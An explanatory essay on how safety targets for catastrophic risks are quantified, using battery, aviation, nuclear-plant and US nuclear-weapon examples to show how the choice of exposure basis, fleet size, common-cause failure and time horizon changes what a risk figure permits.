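# How safety targets for catastrophic risks are quantified, and what they are stated per

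## What a safety target has to say

A safety target is a numerical limit on how often, or with what probability, a technology may cause some serious harm. Regulators and engineers set such targets for airliners, nuclear power stations, rockets, chemical works and weapons, where an accident can kill many people and cannot be ruled out. The figures are usually very small, and each is stated per some unit, such as an hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper on how AI developers might set similar limits, cites two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. These numbers alone don't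 show which industry is stricter, because the aviation figure is for the loss of an aircraft in an hour of flying, while the nuclear figure is for the death of one person in a year of a plant's operation.

The meaning of a risk figure depends heavily on what it is stated per. Suppose a home solar battery can, very rarely, explode. The manufacturer installs one million of them in the same year, and each works for twenty years. In any year, one battery in a thousand goes through a house fire, which makes 20,000 fires over the whole period. The manufacturer announces that the risk of an explosion is "one in a million".

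| One in a million per… | Arithmetic | Explosions to expect in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| battery lifetime | 1,000,000 lifetimes × 0.000001 | 1 |
| battery per year | 20,000,000 battery-years × 0.000001 | 20 |
| house fire | 20,000 fires × 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| all batteries together, over twenty years | 1 fleet × 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The loosest reading allows 20 million times as many explosions as the strictest. The reading per house fire also excludes batteries that explode when there is no fire in the house.

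A complete target specifies six things, each of which affects what a manufacturer has to build or prove. They are the outcome, the number, the basis (what the number is per), the causes that count, whether the number is a limit, a goal or a design target, and the confidence that the evidence must reach. For a battery, a complete target might read: "The probability that a battery explodes, from any cause except deliberate attack, must not exceed one in a million per battery per year, and the manufacturer must show this with 90 per cent confidence."

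### The number and its basis

A safety target that gives the probability of an accident must also state the exposure, which is the amount of use or time over which the risk accumulates, such as hours, years, kilometres or launches. Without it the probability is incomplete, because the chance of an accident grows with exposure. A battery with a one-in-a-million chance of exploding today has a larger chance of exploding this year, and a larger one still over twenty years. The British Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) includes this requirement in its definition of risk, as the probability of a specified event "in a specified period or as the result of a specified situation".

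The same document puts the risk of death at 1 in 25,000 for both surgical anaesthesia and rock climbing, but the anaesthesia figure is per operation and the climbing figure is per hour. Both figures are old, and the Executive notes that the climbing figure now holds only for solo climbers. Someone who climbs alone for five hours every weekend has a yearly risk of 260 hours × 1/25,000, or about 1 in 100, while a patient who has one operation that year has a 1 in 25,000 risk from the anaesthesia.

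Engineers often prefer to state a rate, which is the expected number of events per amount of exposure. One example is one explosion per million battery-years. A battery-year is one battery in service for one year, so ten batteries for a year and one battery for ten years both make ten battery-years. *Definition of Risk*, part of a TU Delft textbook for engineers, generally expresses probability per unit of time, so a risk measured in money is in euros per year. *MIL-STD-882D*, an older edition of the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, offers sample contract wording that limits the rate of catastrophic mishaps "per operational hour" and leaves the figure blank for each programme to fill in.

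Multiplying a rate by an exposure gives an expected number, which is the average number of events that the rate implies. For the batteries, one explosion per million battery-years × 20 million battery-years = 20 explosions. The actual number may differ from this average, so there might be 14 explosions or 27. Unlike a probability, an expected number can exceed one. When the expected number is tiny, it almost equals the probability of at least one event, and people can use the two terms interchangeably without harm. The difference matters when the fleet is large or the period is long.

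The basis also depends on what counts as one item. A unit is the single item to which a target applies. If the battery contains 100 cells and any one of them can blow up the whole battery, a target of one in a million per cell allows one in ten thousand per battery. The manufacturer can truthfully quote either figure. Under the current American standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system includes not just hardware but also the software, facilities, personnel, data and services needed for a function, so the battery's system would include the installer and the program that controls charging. A fleet is all the units of a kind in service at the same time.

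Even verbal scales need separate definitions for a single item and a fleet. In *Mishap Risk Management Process Probability Categories*, a US Army table, a "frequent" mishap has a probability above one in ten over the life of a single item, but for a fleet "frequent" means that the fleet experiences the mishap continuously. The table has two further columns, for an individual soldier and for all soldiers exposed to the hazard. An officer who hears that a mishap is "likely" therefore needs to know which column the word came from to know how probable the mishap is.

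### Targets that start from an accident

The house-fire row in the table is a conditional target, which limits the probability of catastrophe given that some event, such as a fire or a crash, has happened. An unconditional target covers everything that may happen during the exposure, including the chance that a fire breaks out. Multiplying a conditional target by the frequency of the triggering event gives the unconditional limit for that event. If there is one fire per thousand batteries a year, a conditional target of one explosion per million fires becomes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one explosion in a fire per billion battery-years.

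The conditional form is defensible because the manufacturer controls the battery's casing but not how carefully people cook, and because a laboratory can put batteries in a furnace but cannot observe a million households for twenty years. However, a conditional target does not limit the total number of explosions. If house fires became ten times as common, explosions in fires would too, and the manufacturer would still meet its target. Limiting the total requires a second figure, either for fires or for explosions from all causes.

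### The outcome, and who bears it

The same level of safety gives different numbers for explosions and for deaths. If one battery explosion in ten kills somebody, a target of one in a million for explosions amounts to one in ten million for fatal explosions. Targets for deaths also differ in whether they limit the risk to each person or to the population as a whole.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that one person at a stated place, or in a stated group, dies from the hazard. The choice of group matters because averaging over people who are mostly not exposed can make a dangerous activity look safe. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of a national average risk of death from hang-gliding of 1 in 20 million, which it calls meaningless because almost nobody hang-glides. Its table lists the risk to participants as 1 in 670 per year.

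Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people, counted over everyone exposed. Suppose the battery manufacturer runs a depot, and each person living beside the fence has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in an explosion there. Ten people live beside the fence until a developer builds flats, which raises the number to 1,000. Each resident's individual risk stays the same, but the expected number of deaths rises a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year, and a single bad explosion could now kill hundreds. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria*, a consultancy paper on industrial hazards, gives the example of two operators working in the same spot, where the presence of a colleague raises the risk to the group but not to either operator individually.

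Expected deaths are a poor measure of societal risk on their own. One depot might kill one person every thousand years on average, and another might kill 1,000 people once in a million years. Both average 0.001 deaths a year. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with frequent small accidents. They define risk as a full list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A target cannot include the whole list, but it can specify a size of accident. The Health and Safety Executive does this when it reports that chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths have historically happened about 0.25 times a year worldwide, or once every four years. Its account of societal risk also includes ruined land, the cost of the emergency,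 and the shock to political life.

### The causes that count

A manufacturer may calculate that faulty components will make one battery in a million explode each year. If mistakes by installers add another three in a million, the total is four in a million, and the battery meets a target of one in a million only if the target excludes installers' mistakes. The probability levels in the older American standard, from the Department of Defense, cover mishaps caused by personnel error, environmental conditions, inadequate design and deficient procedures, as well as component failure.

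A safety target needs to state which kinds of misuse count, including sabotage, or people may argue about it after the event. The Department of Defense currently defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. Under that definition, an owner who rewires the battery to charge faster and blows up the garage has caused a mishap. If an arsonist rewired the battery the same way to blow up the garage on purpose, the explosion would not count against the target, however easy the design made it.

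These choices can change a figure substantially. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive put the chance that plant failure would lead to an uncontrolled release from a nuclear reactor at about one in a million per year. After allowing for factors it could not then quantify, including human behaviour, it gave a range of one in a million to one in 100,000. In the 1992 revision it concluded that good design could keep the effect of such factors on large releases below a factor of ten. Even with good design, then, two analysts' estimates could differ by almost a factor of ten because only one of them included factors such as human behaviour.

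There are also causes that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick deal with these by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability too. The evidence for that probability is that no such event has occurred in all the years of experience so far. This method at least includes unknown causes in the estimate, but a short record without surprises cannot support a very small probability.

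### Limit, goal or design target

"Safety target" can mean a limit, a goal or a design target, so it should be clear which one is meant. A limit is a level that must not be exceeded, a goal is a level to aim at, and a design target is a level that engineers use to size components. For the battery, a regulator might forbid sales above one explosion per 100,000 battery-years and ask the industry to aim for one per million. The manufacturer might then tell its engineers to design the fuse for one per ten million, because the fuse is only one of several parts that can fail.

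A safety target has to specify how binding its figure is. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested one in 100,000 per year as the limit of acceptable risk to any member of the public. Britain's Health and Safety Executive interpreted this as his condition for accepting that one station. It kept one in 10,000 per year as the maximum for any large industrial plant and adopted his figure as a "benchmark" that new nuclear stations should generally meet but older ones need not. The word "target" does not always imply a requirement. In American military usage, "target risk" means the level of risk that a programme manager plans to reach once the safety measures are in place.

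### The confidence required

Nobody directly observes a rate of one in a million before a product goes on sale, so engineers estimate it, and their estimate covers a range of values. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two ideas that are often both called "probability". A frequency is how often something would happen over many trials, which is a fact about the world that could in principle be measured. The rates above are frequencies. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief. A target can be written as a requirement that combines the two, such as "we are 90% confident that the frequency is not larger than" some value.

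Suppose the manufacturer's best estimate for the battery is one explosion per two million battery-years, but it has run so few tests that it can say with 90 per cent confidence only that the rate is below one per 200,000. If the limit is one per million, a regulator who asks for the best estimate will approve the battery, and a regulator who asks for 90 per cent confidence will reject it on the same evidence.

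## From one unit to a fleet, and from a year to a lifetime

A buyer can judge a single battery from a limit of one explosion per million battery-years. A regulator also needs to know how many explosions to expect from all the batteries together, and how likely at least one explosion is. Both depend on the rate for one battery, the number of batteries and the length of time.

### The chance of at least one event

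Write λ for the rate per unit-year, N for the number of units in service and T for the number of years. The expected number of events, m, is the product of the three:

m = λ × N × T

To find the probability of at least one event, divide the whole exposure into a very large number of slices, n, each so small that it has room for one event at most. Each slice has a probability m/n of containing an event and 1 − m/n of containing none. If the slices are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no effect on the others, the probability that none of them contains an event is (1 − m/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, this product approaches exp(−m), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −m. It follows that

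probability of at least one event = 1 − exp(−m)

This is the Poisson formula, which is standard for rare independent events. The table applies it to a rate of 1 in 10 million per unit-year over ten years, assuming the owners replace any unit that fails.

| Fleet | Expected number of events in ten years | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 units | 0.01 | 1% |
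| 1,000,000 units | 1 | 63% |

The largest fleet has a 37 per cent chance of no event, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. With ten million units, the expected number of events would be 10 and the probability of at least one would be 99.995 per cent. With a hundred million, the expected number would be 100, but the probability could hardly rise. The expected number is therefore more useful for very large fleets.

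Risk accumulates over years as it does over units. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to about 1 per cent over ten years and 9.5 per cent over a hundred. The last figure is slightly below 10 per cent because some centuries would have more than one accident.

The rate can change over time. Statisticians call the rate at a given moment the hazard. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the general rule that the probability of getting through a period without the event is exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the period. If the hazard is constant, age makes no difference, so a battery with ten years of service is as likely to explode next year as a new one. For equipment that wears out, a constant rate is only an approximation.

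### Working back from a permitted total

A regulator can run the calculation in reverse, starting with the total that it will permit and finding the limit for one unit. If the permitted total is an expected number, m, the limit is

λ = m / (N × T)

If the permitted total is a probability, P, the regulator first converts it into an expected number of events, m = −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm. To keep the chance of any event in ten years to 1 per cent, each unit's risk must stay below about 1 in 100,000 per year in a fleet of 100, 1 in 10 million in a fleet of 10,000, and 1 in a billion in a fleet of a million.

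*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on settlements in space, uses the design example of a settlement with a 99 per cent chance of getting through a century without catastrophe. The formula converts this to a limit of about 1 in 10,000 per year on the chance of catastrophe. The paper also derives a conditional target, which limits how often the crew may fail to restore a system after it breaks down. If a type of breakdown happens once every ten years, and the designers allow it to cause harm at most once in 10,000 years, the crew may fail to restore the system in at most one breakdown in 1,000.

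The same steps can turn an alarming national figure into a rate for one installation. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who said in 1985 that the Commission put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. A 50 per cent probability corresponds to 0.69 expected accidents, which, spread over 100 reactors for twenty years, is about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year. Someone who heard only the rate per reactor-year might find it reassuring, although it describes the same danger.

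The limit for one unit has to tighten as the fleet grows, because a fixed rate permits more accidents with every unit added. For example, American commercial aviation had 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997). That rate was low, but it had stayed flat for two decades while traffic grew. Boeing projected that unless the worldwide rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015. The Commission recommended cutting the fatal accident rate to a fifth of its level within ten years. With that cut, the number of accidents would have fallen to two-fifths of what it was even if traffic had doubled.

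Europe's air traffic regulators built traffic growth into the limit. EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) shows countries how to set a limit on accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes. A country takes the yearly number of such accidents from its records and divides it by the flight hours it expects in 2015, on the principle that the number of accidents must not rise. It then compares the result with the European limit of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours and adopts the European figure if its own is looser. A country with one such accident every twenty years and a forecast of two million flight hours would get 2.5 per 100 million, so it would have to use 1.55. With a forecast of five million hours, it would get 1 per 100 million and could choose either figure. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic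 control, similarly aims to cut the risk per flight hour enough that fatal accidents per year do not increase, however much traffic grows.

This method depends on an accurate traffic forecast. For countries without one, EUROCONTROL's guidance suggests assuming growth of 2.5, 3.6 or 4.7 per cent a year, preferably the highest. Over twelve years, the highest rate adds 74 per cent to traffic and the lowest 34 per cent. A country that plans for low growth and gets high growth can meet its hourly limit and still have more accidents, which is one reason to review the limit regularly.

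EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) gives the European limit both as 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours and as 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights. The two agree only if the average flight lasts about an hour and a half. If flights became twice as long, the hourly limit would permit twice as many accidents per flight as the per-flight limit. Either figure covers all of air traffic management, so engineers have to divide it up before applying it to a single hazard.

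### Units that fail together

The formula for the expected number of events holds whether or not the units are independent, but the formula for the probability of at least one event requires independence. Suppose that each of 1,000 units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year. The expected number of failures is one. If the units are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, and the chance that all of them fail is negligible. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail, and otherwise none does.

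Whether correlation increases the risk depends on the outcome the target is meant to prevent. If a single explosion counts as a catastrophe, correlation makes a catastrophe about 630 times less likely. But a fire brigade that can handle three exploding batteries in a year may be unable to handle a thousand in one night. The chance of ten or more explosions is about 1 in 10 million if the batteries fail independently and 1 in 1,000 if their failures are perfectly correlated, although every battery meets the same limit in both cases.

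Failures across a fleet are often correlated because engineers don't know whether the shared design is flawed. "One in 1,000" may mean that one battery in every thousand leaves the factory with a bad weld, which inspectors can check by opening enough batteries. It may also mean that engineers see a 1 in 1,000 chance of a design flaw that will make every battery explode in the first severe winter. Each buyer faces the same risk either way, but the manufacturer and the fire brigade face scattered failures in the first case and a small chance of every battery exploding in the same winter in the second.

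Most fleets lie between these extremes. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a design fault, a power cut or a maintenance mistake, makes many units or safeguards fail together. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include such failures. It attributes a fraction β (beta) of each unit's probability of failure, p, to common causes, and the rest, 1 − β, to causes that affect one unit at a time. PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* states the main assumption, that every unit in the group fails when the common cause occurs. For the 1,000 units, a β of 10 per cent gives a common-cause probability of 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

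| Share of failures from common causes (β) | Expected number of failures | At least one unit fails | All 1,000 units fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 63% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 59% | 0.01% |
| 100% (perfectly correlated) | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The model is particularly useful for backup systems. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one of them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when called on. An engineer who treats them as independent multiplies the two figures and gets one in a million for the loss of both. If β is 10 per cent, the probability is

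βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. A third pump of the same kind would almost eliminate the second term and leave the first as it was. The plant would gain more from a pump by another manufacturer, with its own power supply and maintenance crew, because these lower β.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in less obvious ways. A space settlement might have reserves of air and water to last through repairs. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* points out that contamination can both use up the reserves faster and lengthen the repairs. Designers who estimate the probabilities of these two problems separately and multiply them would underestimate the chance of the fatal case, in which both happen together.

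The beta-factor model also has weaknesses. Its result depends on which units the analyst groups together. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings and have a high potential to fail together. Its report called for revised guidance on how to define these groups and on causes that affect more than one reactor, since uncertainty about these matters could in some cases lead analysts to overestimate the danger. The all-or-nothing assumption is also crude for a large fleet, where a fault may affect only one production batch. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities for losing two units, three units and so on, but they need more data. Copies of one AI model might be closer to the all-or-nothing case, since they share the same flaws.

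### Constant and falling limits

If an activity goes on for ever, any constant yearly risk makes an accident almost certain eventually, and a lower risk only delays it. The engineer Martin Hellman illustrates this with Russian roulette in his 1980s essay *Nuclear War*. Someone who plays with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone with a six-chambered one, but playing once a day still carries about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month. By the formula above, the chance reaches 63 per cent after 600 days and 95 per cent after five years.

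A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year permits a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century, 9.5 per cent in a thousand years and 63 per cent in ten thousand. This accumulation matters much more for something people intend to keep indefinitely, such as a nuclear arsenal, than for a battery that its owner will scrap after twenty years.

Hellman argues that a century of small daily risks makes nuclear war "virtually inevitable". The arithmetic alone does not establish this, because the probability depends on the size of the risk. A 95 per cent chance within a century would require a yearly risk of about 3 per cent. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) states that a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years. But 8,000 years contain 200 periods of forty years, so the expected number of wars is about 2 and the probability of at least one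 is about 87 per cent.

A yearly limit that falls fast enough keeps the total bounded, even over an unlimited time. Suppose the risk in the first year is r, and each year's risk is a fraction b of the risk in the year before. The expected number for all time is

r + rb + rb² + … = r / (1 − b)

The Strategist quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls to 80 per cent of its previous value each year, the total for all time is 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent. A constant 1 per cent would pass that total in its sixth year. *Survival Strategies* (2008) calls 1/(1 − b) the "years at risk", where b is the ratio of each year's probability to the previous year's. This is the number of years at the starting level that would add up to the same total. Garwin's series has five years at risk. If the risk halved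 every year, there would be two years at risk, and the total would never exceed 2 per cent even though the yearly risk never reached zero.

A falling limit does not by itself guarantee a small total risk. If the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a hundredth of itself each year, the total exposure equals 100 years at the starting risk, and the chance of catastrophe over all time is 63 per cent. If the risk instead falls to 1/2 of 1 per cent in the second year, 1/3 of 1 per cent in the third, 1/4 of 1 per cent in the fourth and so on, the sum grows without bound and catastrophe is certain in the end. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of human lifespans, gives the general condition that an event has a chance of never happening only if its hazard, added up over all time, is finite.

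The limit per unit also has to fall faster than the fleet grows. If regulators cut the permitted accident rate per unit by 10 per cent a year while the number of units rises by 20 per cent a year, the total number of accidents permitted still rises by 8 per cent a year (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

Garwin's starting figure of 1 per cent is an assumption. Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, according to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*. The Strategist's article raises a more fundamental objection, that the years are not independent because people react to what has just happened. It argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. One reply is that nobody can predict when the next crisis will come, so a constant rate may still be the best forecast available.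 It would then be reasonable to use that rate to estimate the total risk over many years, but not the risk in any particular year.

### Averages and peaks

Averaging a rate over time preserves the total but can hide when the danger occurs. Suppose the batteries just meet a limit of one explosion per million battery-years, and nine-tenths of the explosions happen in the hottest week of the year. During that week the rate is 47 times the limit, and for the rest of the year it is about a tenth of the limit. The owners could remove most of the risk by switching the batteries off for that week, but they would have no reason to if they looked only at the yearly figure. The hot week also affects every battery in the region at once, so the explosions would cluster.

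The contrast is far greater for nuclear war. Hellman cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Spread over the forty years of deterrence up to Hellman's essay, a one-in-three chance is about 1 per cent a year. That average would have badly misled anyone judging, in October 1962, how much risk an air strike on Cuba would add.

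An average over units can hide bad ones in the same way. Suppose 990 units in a fleet of 1,000 each have a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, and the other ten each have a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average is about one in a million, and the ten bad units account for 91 per cent of the total risk. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security noted that accident rates in some parts of the world were ten or more times the American rate. If traffic grew mainly in those regions, the world average would rise even if flying became no more dangerous anywhere.

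It is not always clear whether such differences are real. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the published risk figures of Wolf Creek and Callaway, two American nuclear plants built to the same design. Some events were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the reactor core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. The group presents this as evidence that the calculations are unreliable. If it is right, an average of the two plants' figures mixes two methods of calculation and may describe neither plant.

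A regulator can deal with peaks by setting two limits, one on the average and a looser one on the rate for any single unit at any time. The second limit is harder to check, because one unit or one week provides much less evidence than a whole fleet does over a year.

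## Targets per weapon and per accident in the nuclear stockpile

In the 1950s the American military worked out how safe one nuclear weapon had to be by first deciding how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could bear. The question had become urgent because designers were starting to seal the nuclear material inside the weapon. In earlier bombs, crews kept the core apart from the explosives until shortly before use, so a plane crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the sealed weapons relied instead on switches and similar devices, and that a loose wire could close some of the switches.

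### A national total from natural disasters

The total came from a 1955 study by the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Development. The study appears to be unavailable, according to Hellman's post for the Federation of American Scientists, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) describes its method and results. The Army's analysts assigned each major American catastrophe of the previous fifty years an equivalent explosive yield, based on the deaths and property damage it caused. They then plotted how often catastrophes of each size happened. They reasoned that since the nation had survived these catastrophes, it could survive nuclear accidents of the same size at a similar rate. For peacetime, they proposed roughly a tenth of that rate.

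The table gives the peacetime limits as Hellman transcribed them in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The last column shows the result of the Poisson formula for ten years.

| Yield of the weapon | Accidental explosions allowed per year | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 99.99% |
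| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) | 99.95% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 (1 in 3,300) | 99.7% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 (1 in 500) | 98% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 (1 in 125) | 92% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 (1 in 20) | 61% |

Each limit applies to all American weapons in its range combined, not to each weapon separately. Readers can easily miss this in the best-known account, Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), which gives the acceptable yearly risk as 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. Together, the rows allow 0.06 explosions a year, or about one every 17 years, and a 45 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. Most of this risk comes from the smallest weapons, but the other five rows alone allow a 10 per cent chance per decade.

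Hellman suspects the work was sloppy. He infers that the Army wanted accidental explosions to kill no more Americans per year, on average, than natural disasters did, a number he puts at about 500. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would then imply that one explosion above 10 megatons kills 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time. But his calculation leaves out the tenfold reduction for peacetime. With the disaster rate before that reduction, about 1 in 10,000, the implied toll falls to 5 million. It falls further if the Army compared each explosion only with disasters of similar size, as the 1957 report suggests, because most of the 500 deaths come from much smaller disasters.

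A more serious weakness is that the Army must have extended the top of the curve far beyond its data, because fifty years of records cannot show how often a once-in-10,000-years disaster happens.

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint military body, adopted the Army's figures as the most comprehensive available but called them "debatable". It noted that people see an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame the military and scientists for a nuclear accident. It also feared that commanders might mistake an accidental explosion for an enemy attack and retaliate. Floods and tornadoes don't carry that danger, so equating a nuclear accident with a natural disaster that causes the same deaths and damage understates how bad the accident could be.

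### The limit for one weapon

To turn the national total into a requirement for designers, the Project used the formula

P = A × L / N

where P is the permitted probability that one weapon explodes accidentally during its time in the stockpile, A is the number of accidental explosions allowed per year in its yield range, L is the weapon's life in years, and N is the number of such weapons. The Project assumed a life of ten years. Censors removed its assumed numbers of weapons from the declassified copy, but 1,000 weapons above 10 megatons would give 0.00001 × 10 / 1,000, or 1 in 10 million each.

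The Project recommended a design goal of less than 1 in 10 million per weapon per stockpile life. The goal covered all causes, including component failure, human error, handling accidents and sabotage.

The report calculated the "assurance" that no accident would happen, which was 0.99 for the three largest yield ranges and 0.98, 0.92 and 0.60 for the smaller ones. The report rejected this last figure as too low and set a stricter limit than the formula gave for weapons below one kiloton. Hellman found the figures puzzling because the report did not state what period they covered. His colleague Richard Duda worked out that it was ten years, which both thought far too short. Over thirty years, an assurance of 0.60 falls to about 0.22.

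The Project expected that some weapons could not meet the design goal and remain usable, since every added safety device is another part that can fail when the weapon is supposed to work. It set looser maximum limits for those weapons. Weapons above one kiloton still had to meet 1 in 10 million in ordinary storage, but ready weapons, such as those loaded on aircraft or missile launchers, did not. The Project used the full natural-disaster rate for ready weapons and assumed that they would make up only a tenth of the stockpile. Allowing ten times as many explosions from a tenth as many weapons loosens the limit on each weapon a hundredfold. The Project settled on 1 in 50,000 per stockpile life for ready weapons above 10 kilotons and 1 in 10,000 for smaller ones. It allowed 1 in 1,000 once a bomber crew had started the drop sequence, because the weapon was about to explode anyway and the concern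 was the safety of the aircraft.

The table applies the limits for ready weapons to a stockpile of 10,000 over ten years.

| Limit per ready weapon | A tenth of the stockpile ready | The whole stockpile ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (above 10 kilotons) | 0.02 explosions expected; 2% chance of at least one | 0.2 expected; 18% chance |
| 1 in 10,000 (below 10 kilotons) | 0.1 expected; 10% chance | 1 expected; 63% chance |

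Weaver, citing Schlosser, gives the risk per decade for weapons loaded on planes as one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb. These figures match the last column, which assumes all 10,000 weapons are ready, except that the expected number of one for an atomic bomb does not mean a 100 per cent risk. Under the Project's own assumption, the risks would be about 2 per cent for a hydrogen bomb and about 10 per cent for an atomic bomb.

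However, the Project warned that new ways of operating could greatly increase the number of ready weapons, which would break this assumption and invalidate its figures. In the 1960s the Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. If that had doubled the number of ready weapons, the total number of permitted accidents would also have doubled, even though every weapon still met its limit.

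The Project also assumed that only one weapon would explode in an accident. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned this in 1960 and again in 1975, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents. They were concerned that one exploding weapon might set off others beside it in a bomber or storage site, and they called this concern POPCORN. The number of accidents would stay the same, but a single accident could be much larger than the one the Army had compared with a natural disaster.

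Finally, the Project had to decide how much of the permitted risk could come from component failure. Engineers could make components more reliable but had little control over human error. On the basis of "educated guesses", the Project assumed that component failure caused about a tenth as many accidents as human error, so it limited component failure to a tenth of the permitted risk, or 1 in 100 million per weapon. It then applied that limit to the warhead alone. If the aircraft or missile and the equipment connecting it to the warhead were each allowed a tenth as well, component failure could account for three-tenths of the permitted risk. The Project considered this unimportant next to the uncertainty in all the figures.

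### The Walske criteria

A decade later, the basis for these probabilities was in dispute again. Weaver reports that some agencies calculated the probability of a nuclear explosion given that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all weapons, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. Two crashes of American bombers, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, added to the pressure for a clear standard.

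Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, issued one in March 1968. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces its two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

- In normal environments, it must not exceed 1 in a billion per bomb or warhead lifetime. These are the expected conditions of storage and operation, in which the weapon must remain fully reliable.
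- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in a million per warhead exposure or accident. These are conditions such as fires, crashes and lightning strikes, in which the weapon need not work afterwards.

Both limits apply only before the weapon receives the pre-arm signal, which must precede the final steps of arming and firing. They also cover only malfunctions of the weapon's components when the weapon receives no input except specified signals, such as those for monitoring. The criteria therefore don't cover a saboteur who sends the arming signals, although the 1957 design goal had included sabotage. The Department of Energy's 2009 version, quoted in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), no longer mentions component malfunctions and limits the second criterion to "credible" accidents.

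Wolfgang also limits the outcome to a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. At Palomares the conventional explosives in two bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Neither bomb would have breached the criteria, because neither produced a nuclear explosion.

Even this careful wording left room for argument about whether the limit applied to the warhead or to the whole weapon system. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes a 1972 meeting on the Army's Safeguard anti-missile system. The Army presented a limit of 1 in 100,000 per accident, and Walske demanded to know what had happened to his 1 in a million. The Army's briefer replied that the warhead alone still met 1 in a million and that the rest of the allowance went to the equipment connecting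 it to the missile. That gave the connecting equipment nine-tenths of the permitted risk. Walske objected that he had meant his figure to cover the whole system. His letter arguably supports the Army's reading, since it refers to malfunctions of "bomb (warhead)" components.

Walske then asked whether the evidence supported even 1 in 100,000. Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer, answered that nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident. A later review found that a single electrical fault could bypass a safety switch and trigger the launch circuits of one of the missiles.

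### What the criteria allow in a year

The limit for normal environments is 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime. For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, each with a life of thirty years, this adds up to 1 in 100,000 over the thirty years, or about 1 in 3 million per year.

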